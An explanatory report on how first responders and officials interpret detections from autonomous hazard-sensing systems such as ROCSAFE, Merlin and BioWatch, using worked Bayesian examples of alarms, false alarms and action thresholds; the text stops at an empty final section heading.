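# Human oversight of autonomous sensing at hazardous incidents: how first responders and investigators interpret AI detections

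## How an autonomous system turns sensor readings into a detection

A sensor at a hazardous scene produces a count, a voltage or a pattern of light, which a system must process in several steps before it can report a hazard. ROCSAFE, an EU research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, combined most of those steps in one system. Its radiation detector contains a scintillator, a material that gives off visible light when gamma rays strike it. A photodetector converts the light into an electrical signal, which shows whether radiation has risen and which radioactive substance is emitting it, according to *Remotely Operated CBRNe Scene Assessment Forensic Examination*, the project's closing report on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results. The system's output is a detection if it reports that a hazard is present, or an identification if it also names the hazard. A detection becomes an alarm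 when a score crosses a threshold that people set beforehand. That threshold and how common the hazard is determine how credible the alarm is.

ROCSAFE stands for Remotely Operated CBRNE Scene Assessment and Forensic Examination, and CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. ROCSAFE aimed to let crime scene investigators learn what hazards were present before they entered a scene.

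### From the survey flight to the ranked procedures

In the system described in *Using a Game Engine to Simulate Critical Incidents and Data Collection* (Smyth, Glavin and Madden, 2018), an operator enters the corners of the area in a web interface, and software covers the area with a grid of points where a drone will take a picture. Neighbouring pictures overlap by about 20 per cent so that a program can stitch them together. The drones fly at a fixed height of 32 metres to avoid obstacles. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view, the paper's formula puts the points about 43 metres apart. The planning program then assigns each drone in turn the nearest untaken point. This usually divides the work evenly, which matters because the survey ends only when the last drone finishes.

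The drones send their pictures and readings to a central hub, where a neural network, Mask R-CNN, puts a box around each object it recognises, traces its outline and labels it. *A Virtual Testbed for Critical Incident Investigation* (Smyth, Abinesh and colleagues, 2018) shows a train and a truck labelled in this way. Another network labels the terrain pixel by pixel so that ground robots can plan a route across it. The object labels draw the investigator's eye to parts of the picture and feed the program that estimates the threat, so a wrong label can also shift the threat estimate. Michael Madden, who coordinated the project, told King (2018), in *Sherlock Drones*, that the software should reduce the load on commanders and point them to things that might be of interest. In King's example, the software flags an area of damaged vegetation, suggests a possible chemical spill and recommends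 taking samples.

The threat program is a probabilistic model written in BLOG, a programming language for situations in which even the number of objects is uncertain. It keeps a probability for each broad type of threat (chemical, biological, or radiological and nuclear) and for particular substances, and revises these as information comes in from the commander, the pictures and the sensors. *A Virtual Environment with Multi-Robot Navigation, Analytics, and Decision Support* (Smyth, Fennell and colleagues, 2018) gives an illustrative sequence. A first responder with a handheld instrument finds radiation in some parts of the scene. Drone pictures then show damaged vegetation there and elsewhere, which either radiation or chemicals could have caused. Drones with radiation sensors fly low over those places and find a source in one of them. Flying low is essential because radiation from a small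 source falls off with the square of the distance, so at the survey height of 32 metres it is about a thousandth as strong as at one metre.

In the last step, a search module takes keywords from the image network, the threat model and the investigators, and ranks standard operating procedures and guidance documents by relevance. It gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare across the library, and uses a prepared list of CBRNE synonyms to help with matching. The ranking changes as new information arrives. Because some keywords come from the threat model, a wrong estimate can put the wrong procedure at the top of the list, and the incident commander, who is in charge of the response, may mistake that result for independent support for the estimate. The commander still assesses the threat and draws up the action and evidence plans, and CORDIS describes the software's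 role as support "as needed".

### Development on a simulated derailment

Smyth and his co-authors built all this around one virtual scene, a derailed train with radioactive cargo in open country, which they made with a commercial game engine. They used a simulation because real incidents are rare, exercises are expensive, and a game engine records exactly where every object is, so it can label training pictures automatically.

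The scene's physics is very simple, though. Radiation comes from a single point, spreads equally in all directions and loses nothing on the way, so its strength at distance *d* is σ/*d*², where σ is the strength at one metre. The formula leaves out walls, wagons and soil. Smyth and colleagues list simplified physics among the drawbacks of virtual environments, and warn that an image model trained on virtual pictures may not perform consistently on real ones. In the companion paper, Smyth, Fennell and colleagues are more hopeful, citing good results with synthetic pictures in self-driving cars and pedestrian detection. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because developers of driving software can collect as many real street photographs as they like to check the transfer, while hardly anyone has photographs of chemical attacks. Neither paper reports how often the network labelled an object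 correctly. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2018, and a current model would recognise a train without training on a virtual derailment. But a simulation whose designers also chose the physics cannot show whether the labels improve the threat estimate at a real scene.

The project later built real vehicles and sensors. It showed them to many outside users at Baldonnel Aerodrome in Dublin in September 2019 and at the port of Sagunto, near Valencia, that November. According to CORDIS, the partners integrated all the subsystems and tested them comprehensively. The closing report doesn't give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or any account of what commanders decided while viewing the display.

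### Updating the threat estimate: an invented example

The ROCSAFE papers describe the threat model without giving its probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the priors, which are the probabilities before any measurement, are 0.6 for a chemical threat, 0.3 for a radiological one and 0.1 for a biological one. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood under each type of threat, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if that threat were present. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

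Suppose a system starts with probabilities of 0.6 that a threat is chemical, 0.3 that it is radiological and 0.1 that it is biological. A handheld instrument then gives a raised radiation reading, which has a likelihood of 0.05 if the threat is chemical, 0.9 if it is radiological and 0.05 if it is biological. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.030, 0.270 and 0.005, which add up to 0.305. The radiological probability is now 0.270 divided by 0.305, or about 0.885. Next a drone photographs damaged vegetation, with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 in the same order. The radiological probability falls to about 0.84, because damaged plants are more likely with a chemical release than with a radioactive source.

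| Stage | Chemical | Radiological | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any measurement | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After the radiation reading | 9.8% | 88.5% | 1.6% |
| After the damaged vegetation | 15.6% | 84.2% | 0.3% |
| After the same radiation reading, counted again | 1.0% | 99.0% | under 0.1% |

The last row mistakenly counts one reading twice. Suppose the instrument uploads its reading automatically, and the responder also reports it by radio to the commander, who types it in. If the model treats the two entries as independent, it multiplies by 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 again, and the radiological estimate rises to 99 per cent even though nobody has taken a new measurement. Each count multiplies the odds of radiological over chemical by 18, so the second count raises them from about 5 to 1 to about 97 to 1.

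Exact copies of a report are easy to catch because a program can compare times and serial numbers. Partial copies are harder. Two instruments of the same make may share a fault, and ten readings from one spot in one minute carry much less information than ten readings from ten places. In a survey like ROCSAFE's, the pictures overlap on purpose, so one patch of dead grass can appear in two of them and produce two labels. The software should therefore use the probability of the second report given both the threat and the first report. For an exact copy that probability is 1 whatever the threat, so the estimate stays at 84 per cent. To do this, the software needs a record of where each report came from. A commander who hears the same finding from three people also needs to know where each of them got it, to judge whether the reports are independent.

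The example also assumes that exactly one of the three threats is present, but a derailed freight train might carry both radioactive material and a toxic chemical. Because the percentages must add up to 100, good evidence of radiation pushes the chemical figure down to 1 per cent even if a tank is leaking. A team that left its chemical protection behind because of that figure would be relying on an artefact of the arithmetic. The example also has no column for "no hazard". Slightly radioactive tiles would raise the radiological estimate just as a dangerous source would, which is how nuisance alarms (alarms set off by something real but harmless) arise. A model can avoid both problems by giving each threat its own yes-or-no probability. BLOG is flexible enough for that, so ROCSAFE itself may not make the one-threat assumption.

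### Who steers and who interprets

An autonomous sensing system may choose where to measure, work out what the measurements mean, or do both, without step-by-step human control. Engineers can build these two abilities separately, and real systems combine them in very different proportions.

| System | Who chooses where to measure | Who interprets the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-service robot of Graz University of Technology (TU Graz), 2025–26 | A pilot, by remote control | A second firefighter, reading the values |
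| Robots in a German nuclear emergency exercise, described in 2022 | An operator, by remote control | People |
| Merlin, a British chemical search robot, 2021 | The robot, within an area the user draws | The sensor detects vapour and software maps it |
| UGV-CBRN, an Austrian research robot, 2023 | The robot, unless the operator overrides it | Software draws the radiation map and an onboard instrument analyses samples |
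| British indoor trial, 2026 | The robots, with a switch to remote control | No details published |
| ROCSAFE, 2016–19 | Software, by planning the survey grid | Software estimates the threat and the commander assesses it |

The Graz robot is, by design, the least autonomous of the recent systems. TU Graz's *Potenzialanalyse kompakter Spürroboter für Einsatzkräfte*, the university's own report on the project, explains that the makers of standard gas detectors allow little direct access to the data. The team therefore strapped a detector to a four-legged robot, pointed a camera at the detector's display and sent the picture to a tablet. In tests at a fire-service training centre in July 2025, the robot coped with steps of up to 22 centimetres, but the radio link reached the required 200 metres in only a few cases and had trouble with basements.

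Two large exercises followed, in September 2025 and February 2026. Firefighters liked the division of labour between the pilot and the person reading the data. TU Graz judged the limited view of the surroundings to be a serious problem in practical use. The university also says the robot significantly cut the time it took to find and rescue a missing person in the February exercise, but it gives no times and describes no comparison run without the robot. The independent observer at the September exercise came from one of the project's partner organisations. TU Graz's press release, *Four-Legged Detection Robots for Safe Firefighting Operations* (2026), calls the field results "extremely promising". The results are promising for getting an instrument into a building, but the team did not measure whether anyone read the instrument correctly or made better decisions because of it.

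A five-day exercise run by KHG, the emergency organisation of the German nuclear industry, shows more clearly how much full remote control demands of the operator. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues took part as trainees and describe the exercise in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022). Three operators in turn drove a robot into a mock-up of a contaminated room, opened a door with a wire loop, picked up an object the size of a battery and put it in a shielded container. They took about 65 minutes on average, and two of the three needed help from a colleague standing near the robot. Chiou and colleagues conclude that the demands on the operator's attention were the main limit on performance, and they recommend variable autonomy, in which control passes back and forth between the person and the software. The exercise could not test this recommendation because KHG's robots had no autonomous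 functions. The evidence is limited to three runs, the participants' own notes and some informal conversations, but it makes it plausible that a person who is busy steering has little attention left for the readings. That is the best argument for automating the driving first.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has gone furthest in that direction. In 2018, troops, police officers and scientists tested four prototypes from its Project Minerva in simulated contaminated scenes at a fire college in Gloucestershire. The prototypes included gas-sensing drones and a ground robot with a neural network that recognises hazard signs. The trials compared the machines' speed and accuracy with those of human response teams, according to the government's announcement, *UK tests life-saving chemical detection robots and drones*, which does not give the results.

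The Merlin robot grew out of Minerva. Forces News' *New Chemical Detection Robot Successfully Trialled* describes how the user marks an area on a map and the robot searches it with a vapour sensor held close to the ground. Dstl's *State-of-the-art robot seeks out chemical agents*, from January 2021, reports autonomous searches of up to 10,000 square metres, with the robot working for several hours at a time. Staff sprayed harmless stand-in chemicals on the ground, and both the robot and specialist teams from the RAF Regiment had to find and map them and plot clean routes through. A squadron spokesperson called it a good benchmark, but Dstl published no scores for either side. The most important missing figure is how often a route that Merlin marked as clean ran through contamination, since people would walk along it.

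Army Technology reported a later five-week trial on Salisbury Plain that put chemical and radiological sensors on Viking, a much larger uncrewed vehicle. Dstl's technical lead, Andy Martin, said in Defense Advancement's *Research into Use of Autonomous Vehicles for CBR Work* that trials with Viking were meant to gather evidence on which operational concepts were likely to succeed, not to develop a new prototype. In April 2026 Dstl described a trial in an empty shopping unit, where robots had to find, sample and clean up contamination. The vehicles drove themselves, and operators could switch them to remote control. Dstl lists the difficulties of working indoors, such as poor light, obstacles and air currents that disturb drones, but does not give detection results or say how often operators took over. The frequency of takeovers would have been a simple measure of how autonomous the robots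 were.

*UGV-CBRN* (Schwaiger, Muster and colleagues, 2024) sits between these extremes. The robot explores and maps on its own. For tasks that carry more responsibility, such as taking a sample or closing a valve, the operator triggers each movement and corrects the position of the arm. If the connection fails, the robot drives back to where it started. (TU Graz had rejected a cheaper tracked robot partly because it kept carrying out its last command when the link broke.) The software makes the radiation map with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that uses the counts along the robot's path to estimate the count in every map cell and the uncertainty of each estimate. In one outdoor run a person drove and only the mapping was automatic, so one robot's position on these two scales can change from task to task. Schwaiger and colleagues tested with real radioactive sources and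 published the resulting maps, but they did not report how far the estimated source positions were from the true ones, and they did no user study.

Newer projects automate more of the interpretation. *Remote-controlled sensor systems and AI detect hazardous substances* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a rover sensor system that first picks out conspicuous objects, such as drums or patches of powder. It then examines them from a few metres away with laser spectroscopy, which identifies a substance by how it interacts with laser light. DLR separates detection (whether a hazardous substance is present) from classification (what type it might be). It has tried the system in the laboratory and on a site that resembles a chemical plant, but has not announced any error rates.

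None of the published accounts of Merlin, UGV-CBRN, the Graz robot and the 2026 shopping-unit trial records whether commanders who saw the machine's output made better decisions about entry, protective clothing or evacuation than commanders who did not. Measuring this would require several commanders to work through the same scenario, with and without the output, including some runs in which the output was wrong. Most of these exercises already had the people and the scenario.

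### How detections go wrong

Many chemical instruments compare a measured pattern with a library of stored ones and report the closest match. A harmless product with a similar pattern can therefore produce a detection, and a mixture can obscure the pattern of a dangerous substance. One remedy is to separate the mixture before measuring it, as ROCSAFE's partners did with gas chromatography, in which the components of a sample travel through a column at different speeds. CORDIS reports that the partners' sensor works in the presence of everyday products such as fuel and paint. Images can be ambiguous too, since plants killed by drought or disease may look the same in drone images as plants killed by a chemical spill.

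A library can also lack the hazard. The biological analyser in ROCSAFE tests for eight disease-causing organisms by copying and recognising stretches of their genetic material. A negative result is evidence only against those eight, so showing "no pathogen found" on a commander's screen would be misleading. A similar problem arose with radiation in 2006, after Alexander Litvinenko was poisoned in London. The counters were working properly, but the poison gave off a kind of radiation that common counters are not built to register. King reports that the initial failure to detect it slowed the police investigation.

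Unfamiliar scenes can also cause errors at earlier stages of processing, sometimes in a component that does not measure the hazard. During the outdoor trial of UGV-CBRN, difficult light disturbed the laser scanner the robot used for mapping, and the map came out in fragments. The software placed the radiation counts on this map, and a single source appeared as a dumbbell-shaped peak. Schwaiger and colleagues recognised the artefact because they knew where the source was. A responder at a real incident would not know, and might reasonably conclude that there were two sources. In another of their trials, a pile of bricks over the source weakened the radiation on one side, an effect that the formula in ROCSAFE's virtual scene leaves out.

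Sensors also drift, so the same concentration starts to give a different reading with age, temperature, humidity or earlier exposure. According to TU Graz's list of requirements, the Austrian fire services asked for a display that shows whether each sensor has a fault and whether its values are plausible or far outside the measuring range. This check catches a broken sensor but is much less useful against slow drift, because a reading that is a third too low still looks plausible. The usual protection against drift is to test the instrument against a known concentration before the operation. None of the published trial accounts includes a measurement of drift.

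A system can also estimate the hazard in places where no sensor has been. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE uses drones and robots to localise radioactive sources, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Quickly and Precisely Localizing Radioactive Material* (2026). The institute's *Autonomous CBRNE mapping and manipulation with exploratory robots* describes a hazard map in which a statistical method fills in the areas that the robot cannot enter. This works well enough where the hazard changes smoothly between measured points, but badly for a leak behind a locked door.

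The problem is worse for gas in a city. One common method only interpolates between measurements, and it tends to misjudge the source if the robot cannot sample close to it, according to *Autonomous search of an airborne release in urban environments* (2021). The other fits a physical model of how gas spreads, which can point to a source the robot has never approached. These models usually assume one source, a constant release and a uniform wind, but the wind between tall buildings is rarely uniform. The 2021 paper still uses such a model, on the grounds that a rough one is good enough to guide the robot's search if the route planning allows for its faults. A commander drawing a cordon needs more accuracy than that. The commander also has to know whether a blank patch on the finished map means that a sensor found nothing there, that the software estimated the value, or that the robot never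 got down to the basement.

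## What an alarm, or the absence of one, tells a responder

Even a properly working sensor in the right place sometimes sounds when there is no hazard and stays silent when there is one. How likely a hazard is after an alarm or a silence depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when the hazard is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the hazard is absent. The base rate is how often the hazard is present in similar situations, whether or not the sensor sounds.

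Sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the base rate together determine the positive predictive value, the probability that the hazard is present given an alarm. People often confuse this with sensitivity. A sensor that catches 95 per cent of hazards may still be wrong in most of its alarms if hazards are rare where it operates. A manufacturer can measure sensitivity and the false-alarm rate in a test chamber, but the base rate depends on where and when the sensor is used.

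Bayes' rule, which the previous section used to weigh three threats against each other, also works for a plain yes or no. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

P(hazard, given an alarm) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

P(hazard, given silence) = (1 − *s*)*b* / [(1 − *s*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)]

In the first formula, *sb* is the share of all cases with both a hazard and an alarm, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share with an alarm but no hazard. The second formula uses the corresponding shares for cases without an alarm.

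### One sensor in two settings

A hypothetical sensor has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. In routine monitoring, such as at a station entrance, the hazard is present in 1 in 1,000 checks. At a scene where people have already collapsed, the commander puts the probability of the hazard at 30 per cent before anyone takes a reading.

| | Routine monitoring, 100,000 checks | Scenes with casualties, 1,000 scenes |
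|---|---|---|
| Hazard present, alarm | 95 | 285 |
| Hazard present, silence | 5 | 15 |
| No hazard, alarm | 1,998 | 14 |
| No hazard, silence | 97,902 | 686 |
| Probability of a hazard after an alarm | 4.5% | 95.3% |
| Probability of a hazard after silence | 0.005% | 2.1% |

The sensor is equally good in both columns. At the station, it gives 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, because so many of the checks there involve no hazard. At the casualty scenes, the absence of an alarm is much less reassuring than at the station, since it leaves about a 1 in 47 chance that the hazard is present.

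Real sensors don't have one fixed sensitivity. In *Biosurveillance* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines a biological detector's probability of detection as its chance of giving a correct result at a given concentration in the air right beside it. A detector can therefore perform very well in a test chamber and still miss a cloud that passes down the next street. The false-alarm rate also needs a unit. If the invented sensor makes one check an hour, a rate of 2 per cent per check means a false alarm about every two days.

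### The probability at which acting pays

Whether 4.5 per cent is a lot depends on what the responder would do about it. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is present, C(false alarm) the cost of acting when there is no hazard, and C(miss) the extra harm from not acting when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Acting is better when the second is larger, which gives the rule:

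act when *p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Suppose that going in without a protective suit when the hazard is present is 50 times as bad as wearing one for nothing. Wearing a suit is then justified if the probability of the hazard is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. An evacuation is far more disruptive and may hurt people, so suppose that failing to evacuate when the hazard is present is only 5 times as bad as evacuating for nothing. The threshold for evacuation is then 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The probability of a hazard after the station alarm is 4.5 per cent, which justifies suits for the team that goes to look, but not evacuating the station.

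At the casualty scene, the starting probability of 30 per cent already exceeds both thresholds, so the commander should order suits and an evacuation before the sensor reports anything. An alarm changes neither decision. If the sensor stays silent, the probability falls to 2.1 per cent. This is well below the threshold for evacuation, so the evacuation is no longer warranted, but it is still just above the threshold for suits, so the suits stay on.

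That last result is sensitive to the starting estimate. If the commander had started from 28 per cent instead of 30, silence would have brought the probability just under the threshold, and nobody at the roadside can estimate it that precisely. A second silent reading would bring the probability clearly below the threshold, to about 0.1 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first.

How to weigh false alarms against missed hazards is also a matter of judgement, and whoever sets the alarm threshold has made part of that judgement in advance. Suppose the manufacturer makes the hypothetical sensor stricter, so that false alarms fall to 0.2 per cent and sensitivity to 80 per cent. An alarm at the station now means a 29 per cent chance of a hazard, enough to justify an evacuation. But if there is no alarm at the casualty scene, the chance of a hazard is still nearly 8 per cent, which is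 far from safe. Because a stricter setting makes an alarm more credible but its absence less reassuring, no single setting works for decisions about both evacuation and protective suits, which call for different levels of evidence.

### False alarms and nuisance alarms at the border

The 2 per cent in the example includes both nuisance alarms, such as those from slightly radioactive tiles, and false alarms, which occur when nothing the sensor is built to detect is present and may be caused by electrical noise or a fault. Both lower the positive predictive value. Replacing a part may stop false alarms but not nuisance alarms, which will probably recur when the measurement is repeated.

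The radiation monitors at American ports and land borders produce huge numbers of nuisance alarms. Cargo such as tile or granite sets off the monitors as trucks and containers pass, because it contains natural uranium and thorium. A customs officer then has to find the source with a handheld detector before the cargo can leave. There were about 1,300 monitors in 2016, according to *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), a release from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

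Until 2014 the monitors generally ran on universal settings that gave most weight to the total amount of radiation. PNNL then developed settings for each monitor based on the cargo that usually passes it. These gave more weight to the energy of the radiation, which helps to tell one radioactive material from another. Alarms fell by an average of 78 per cent at seaports and 44 per cent at land crossings. This came to over 230,000 fewer alarms and 57,000 fewer hours of work a year, or about 15 minutes per alarm. The smaller drop at land crossings suggests that the rate of nuisance alarms depends on the traffic as much as on the monitor.

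PNNL also says that the monitors now detect threats better, but its release gives no detection figures. Those figures matter because raising the threshold also cuts alarms but can miss more threats, as with the stricter version of the invented sensor. PNNL's account still suggests a real gain, because the new method uses the energy of the radiation as well as the amount. That extra information can reduce false alarms and missed threats at the same time.

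Newer hardware did not bring the same improvement. A 2022 GAO review, as reported by the homeland security news site HSToday, found that the planned replacement monitors were more than three years late and had higher nuisance alarm rates in tests than the ones already at the ports. Customs officials partly blamed the specification, which required the new monitors to detect threats the officials considered improbable. If they were right, making the monitors sensitive to very rare events also caused extra alarms on ordinary cargo. Accepting those alarms could still be sensible if the rare event is terrible enough, but the government should make that choice deliberately.

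Meanwhile the customs service had added machine-learning software to at least 60 of the old monitors. Officials told GAO that nuisance alarms at one port had fallen tenfold, but there is again no matching figure for missed threats.

### BioWatch: 149 positive results and no attack

The fullest public record of how officials respond to alarms for a very rare hazard comes from BioWatch, the American network of air samplers for detecting biological attacks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2003, and by 2015 it had about 600 samplers in more than 30 cities. Each sampler draws air through a filter, which a technician takes to a public health laboratory, normally once a day, so the system is not autonomous. A result arrives 12 to 36 hours after the sampler catches the organism.

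According to GAO, the laboratory tests the filter in two stages, both of which use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to copy stretches of DNA. In the screening stage, staff run one test for each organism on the list. If one is positive, they run several more tests that look for other stretches of the same organism's DNA. The laboratory director declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result" only if this verification stage is also positive.

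From 2003 to 2014, laboratories declared 149 of these. None came from an attack or pointed to a danger to public health. All involved two of the organisms, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. Most were for *F. tularensis*, and GAO reports that experts trace them to a harmless relative that lives in the environment.

A close relative of the dangerous species can pass both stages of testing because it can share several stretches of DNA with that species, so the two results are not independent. *The biodefender that cries wolf* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) describes a similar problem with a prototype at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. A sample from the airport tested positive for anthrax, and then tested positive four more times. Four independent alarms from the invented sensor would raise a probability of 0.1 per cent to more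 than 99.9 per cent, but these were repeated tests of one sample. The governor waited for a final round, which was negative, and nobody has found the cause of the earlier positives.

BioWatch's designers had no survey of the organisms that normally live in city air. A Pentagon working group had started to collect this information before BioWatch began, but officials disbanded it in the rush to deploy, according to the Los Angeles Times. Without the survey, nobody could estimate in advance how often harmless organisms would trigger positives, so the programme could measure the rate only after deployment.

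In 2011 and 2012, DHS adopted a stricter criterion for a positive result, new screening tests, and finally a test that separates the dangerous species of *Francisella* from the harmless ones. It had already dropped *Brucella* from the list in 2008, for other reasons. After the last change there were no more actionable results through 2014. GAO did not check whether the changes caused the drop, and it notes that the yearly numbers had varied a great deal before, for unknown reasons. A test that separates the species better makes a positive more credible with little loss elsewhere, while a stricter criterion generally reduces sensitivity.

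#### Whether to call them false positives

DHS has always rejected the term "false positive" for these results. Its chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, said in 2012 that BioWatch had detected naturally occurring organisms 37 times in 7 million tests, and compared it to a smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast (*Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch*, CIDRAP News, 2012). In *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011), a committee of the US National Academies accepted that the tests had found their target DNA, but concluded that for responders, a positive without an attack is a false positive. *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) notes that GAO's report, which cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), contradicted the department's public denials.

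Both sides describe the same events, but whether they call them nuisance alarms or false alarms depends on what they think the test is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect a stretch of DNA, a harmless relative of the tularemia bacterium causes a nuisance alarm, as granite does at the border, but if it is meant to detect the bacterium itself, the alarm is false because the bacterium isn't there. In *The BioWatch Program* (2014), Sandra Smole, a laboratory director in Massachusetts, called the results true positives for the laboratory that officials still had to interpret in context.

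In Bayes' rule, a harmless positive counts as a false alarm, whatever it is called. Garza's figures give about one harmless positive in 190,000 tests, a far lower rate than the invented sensor's one in 50. But if one of the 7 million tests had met a real attack and caught it, there would have been 38 positives, one of them from an attack, and a positive would have meant a 2.6 per cent chance of an attack. The chance is that low because attacks are much rarer than even these false alarms.

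The counts differ. The Los Angeles Times found that federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms by the end of 2008, more than Garza's total for a longer period. GAO's 149 may be higher partly because the programme declares a result for each sampler, so one episode can produce several. If the 149 were independent, the chance that such a result means an attack would be below about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Because they came in clusters, the true upper limit is higher. That limit also applies only to the organisms detected in those results. A verified positive for anthrax would be the first, so officials would have good reason to take it much more seriously.

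The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch produced false alarms and there was no known attack for it to detect, so a device that never alarmed would have had a better record. How much a responder can infer from silence depends on the system's sensitivity, and GAO found that DHS had never set performance requirements against which to judge its tests. Nobody can release live pathogens over a city, so the evidence came from sealed chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models. DHS officials said that the system could detect very large attacks, but GAO concluded that they could not show this with any defined level of confidence.

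#### What officials did with a positive result

An actionable result means that PCR has found DNA, which could come from live or dead bacteria. Finding out whether any are alive, by growing organisms from fresh samples, takes another 24 to 72 hours, according to Smole. Colin Stimmler, who ran BioWatch for New York City's health department, said at a 2013 National Academies workshop that his team would not know at first whether there had been a release, or when, where or how much. One sampler might have caught the edge of a large cloud, or dust from a street vendor's animal hides, according to *Public Health's Perspective on the Role of BioWatch in the Decision-Making Process* (National Academies, 2014).

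The decision belongs to local officials, who confer by telephone within a couple of hours. They consider the weather, reports of sick people and animals, and any intelligence about threats. Some had worked out their own informal version of Bayes' rule. In the San Francisco Bay Area, officials thought a weak signal for tularemia at one sampler was unlikely to mean a release, because the organism lives there. They gave more weight to a strong signal, an organism new to the region, or positives at several samplers. Umair Shah of Harris County, Texas, compared a positive result to a spot on a mammogram, which leads to more tests rather than straight to surgery.

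On the morning of the last day of the 2008 Democratic National Convention in Denver, Colorado officials learned of a BioWatch positive for tularemia at the convention site, where thousands of people would gather before walking to a nearby stadium for Barack Obama's speech. The state's own samplers had found nothing, and hospitals reported no unusual cases. The hospital reports were weak evidence so early, because infections take days to produce symptoms and BioWatch is meant to give warning before they do.

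The officials wanted fresh samples, but one of them told the Los Angeles Times that the sight of protective suits would have "derailed the convention", so they decided to send people to collect them without conspicuous gear. Under the cost rule, the threshold for wearing a suit had risen, because wearing one unnecessarily could now cause a panic rather than just some heat and slow work. The people collecting the samples bore the risk of that choice. Six hours after the first call, the officials concluded that the alarm was false.

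In 2005, samplers on and near the National Mall in Washington picked up signs of tularemia after a weekend when tens of thousands of people visited. The result did not fully meet the criteria for action. Federal officials spent days discussing whether to do nothing or quarantine the Mall. They also delayed a much less drastic step, asking doctors to look out for symptoms, because they feared a panic. The CDC began alerting hospitals six days after the first results, and no one turned out to be ill.

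The Los Angeles Times reported that, as of July 2012, state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out drugs because of a positive result. For evacuations, this fits the cost rule, because a probability of 2 or 3 per cent is well below the 17 per cent threshold. The six days in Washington are harder to defend, since a message to doctors takes little effort and its threshold should be very low, even after allowing for some public alarm. Some officials told the National Academies that they would probably wait for actual patients before giving out preventive drugs. Waiting gives up most of the head start BioWatch is meant to provide, and officials are more tempted to wait after a long run of harmless positives.

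#### The autonomous version and the programme today

DHS had wanted to automate all of this since 2003. The third generation of BioWatch was to be a self-contained laboratory that collected air, tested it every four to six hours and sent out the results without human help. The speed would matter most indoors. Stimmler said it could change New York's system from one that helps doctors treat people after exposure to one that prevents further exposure.

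Health officials were nevertheless wary, largely because of false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate per test, a box that tests six times a day gives six times as many false alarms as one that tests daily. Stimmler calculated that even a failure rate of 0.01 per cent would mean two false positives a year in New York, which he considered unacceptable. His figure implies about 20,000 results a year. At the invented sensor's rate of 2 per cent, the city would have had about 400 false alarms a year.

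They also objected to the form of the result. The laboratory test gives a number that shows roughly how much DNA was on the filter, and David Persse, Houston's public health authority, used it to judge whether a positive looked like the local background. He told CIDRAP News that the new equipment would give only a positive or a negative. Smole and Shah objected similarly to a "red light/green light" signal. An official who sees only the light has to accept how the machine's threshold weighs false alarms against missed detections. With the number, the official can set a low threshold for calling hospitals and a high one for closing a station.

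DHS tested the technology in 2010 and 2011. GAO reported in 2012 that the department estimated the system's lifetime cost at $5.8 billion. DHS cancelled the purchase in April 2014, after difficulties in testing and an analysis that, in its view, showed the advantages did not justify the cost. The benefit of faster detection was also uncertain. Sandia National Laboratories found, in modelling that GAO reviewed, that faster detection saves many lives with some organisms and few with slow-acting ones. Sandia also assumed that the system had detected the attack and that officials responded. Detecting an attack one day sooner helps much less if officials then wait two days for confirmation.

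Later attempts to improve or replace BioWatch have fared no better. DHS ended an upgrade programme in 2018. According to GAO's *Biodefense*, the department's next project, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, combined sensors with machine learning to tell dangerous particles from pollen or dust, but the technologies were still at an early stage in 2021. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported that the department then paused the project to assess what it could do. GAO's main recommendation in 2015 was that DHS establish what BioWatch can detect before upgrading it. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

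The office that ran BioWatch closed in 2026, and DHS divided its work among other parts of the department, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). BioWatch continues under the Federal Emergency Management Agency. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offers $35 million for operations in more than 30 metropolitan areas, where staff still collect filters by hand from over 600 samplers every day. According to DHS's May fact sheet, *BioWatch* (2026), the program covers about a third of the US population and more than 80 special events a year. Neither document gives the number of actionable results since 2014, which an outsider would need to judge whether the new tests have made a positive more credible.

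## What it means to support human judgement and not replace it

A good definition is that a system supports a person's judgement if the person can notice when its output is wrong or incomplete, choose something else for that reason, and make that choice take effect in time. If the outcome would be the same whoever sat at the screen and whatever they knew, the system has replaced their judgement, even if somebody has to press "approve". Who gives the final order is therefore a poor guide. The health officials who disliked a "red light/green light" version of BioWatch would still have decided about evacuations and drugs themselves, but they objected because the light would have settled part of the question before they saw it.

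### Four stages of a decision

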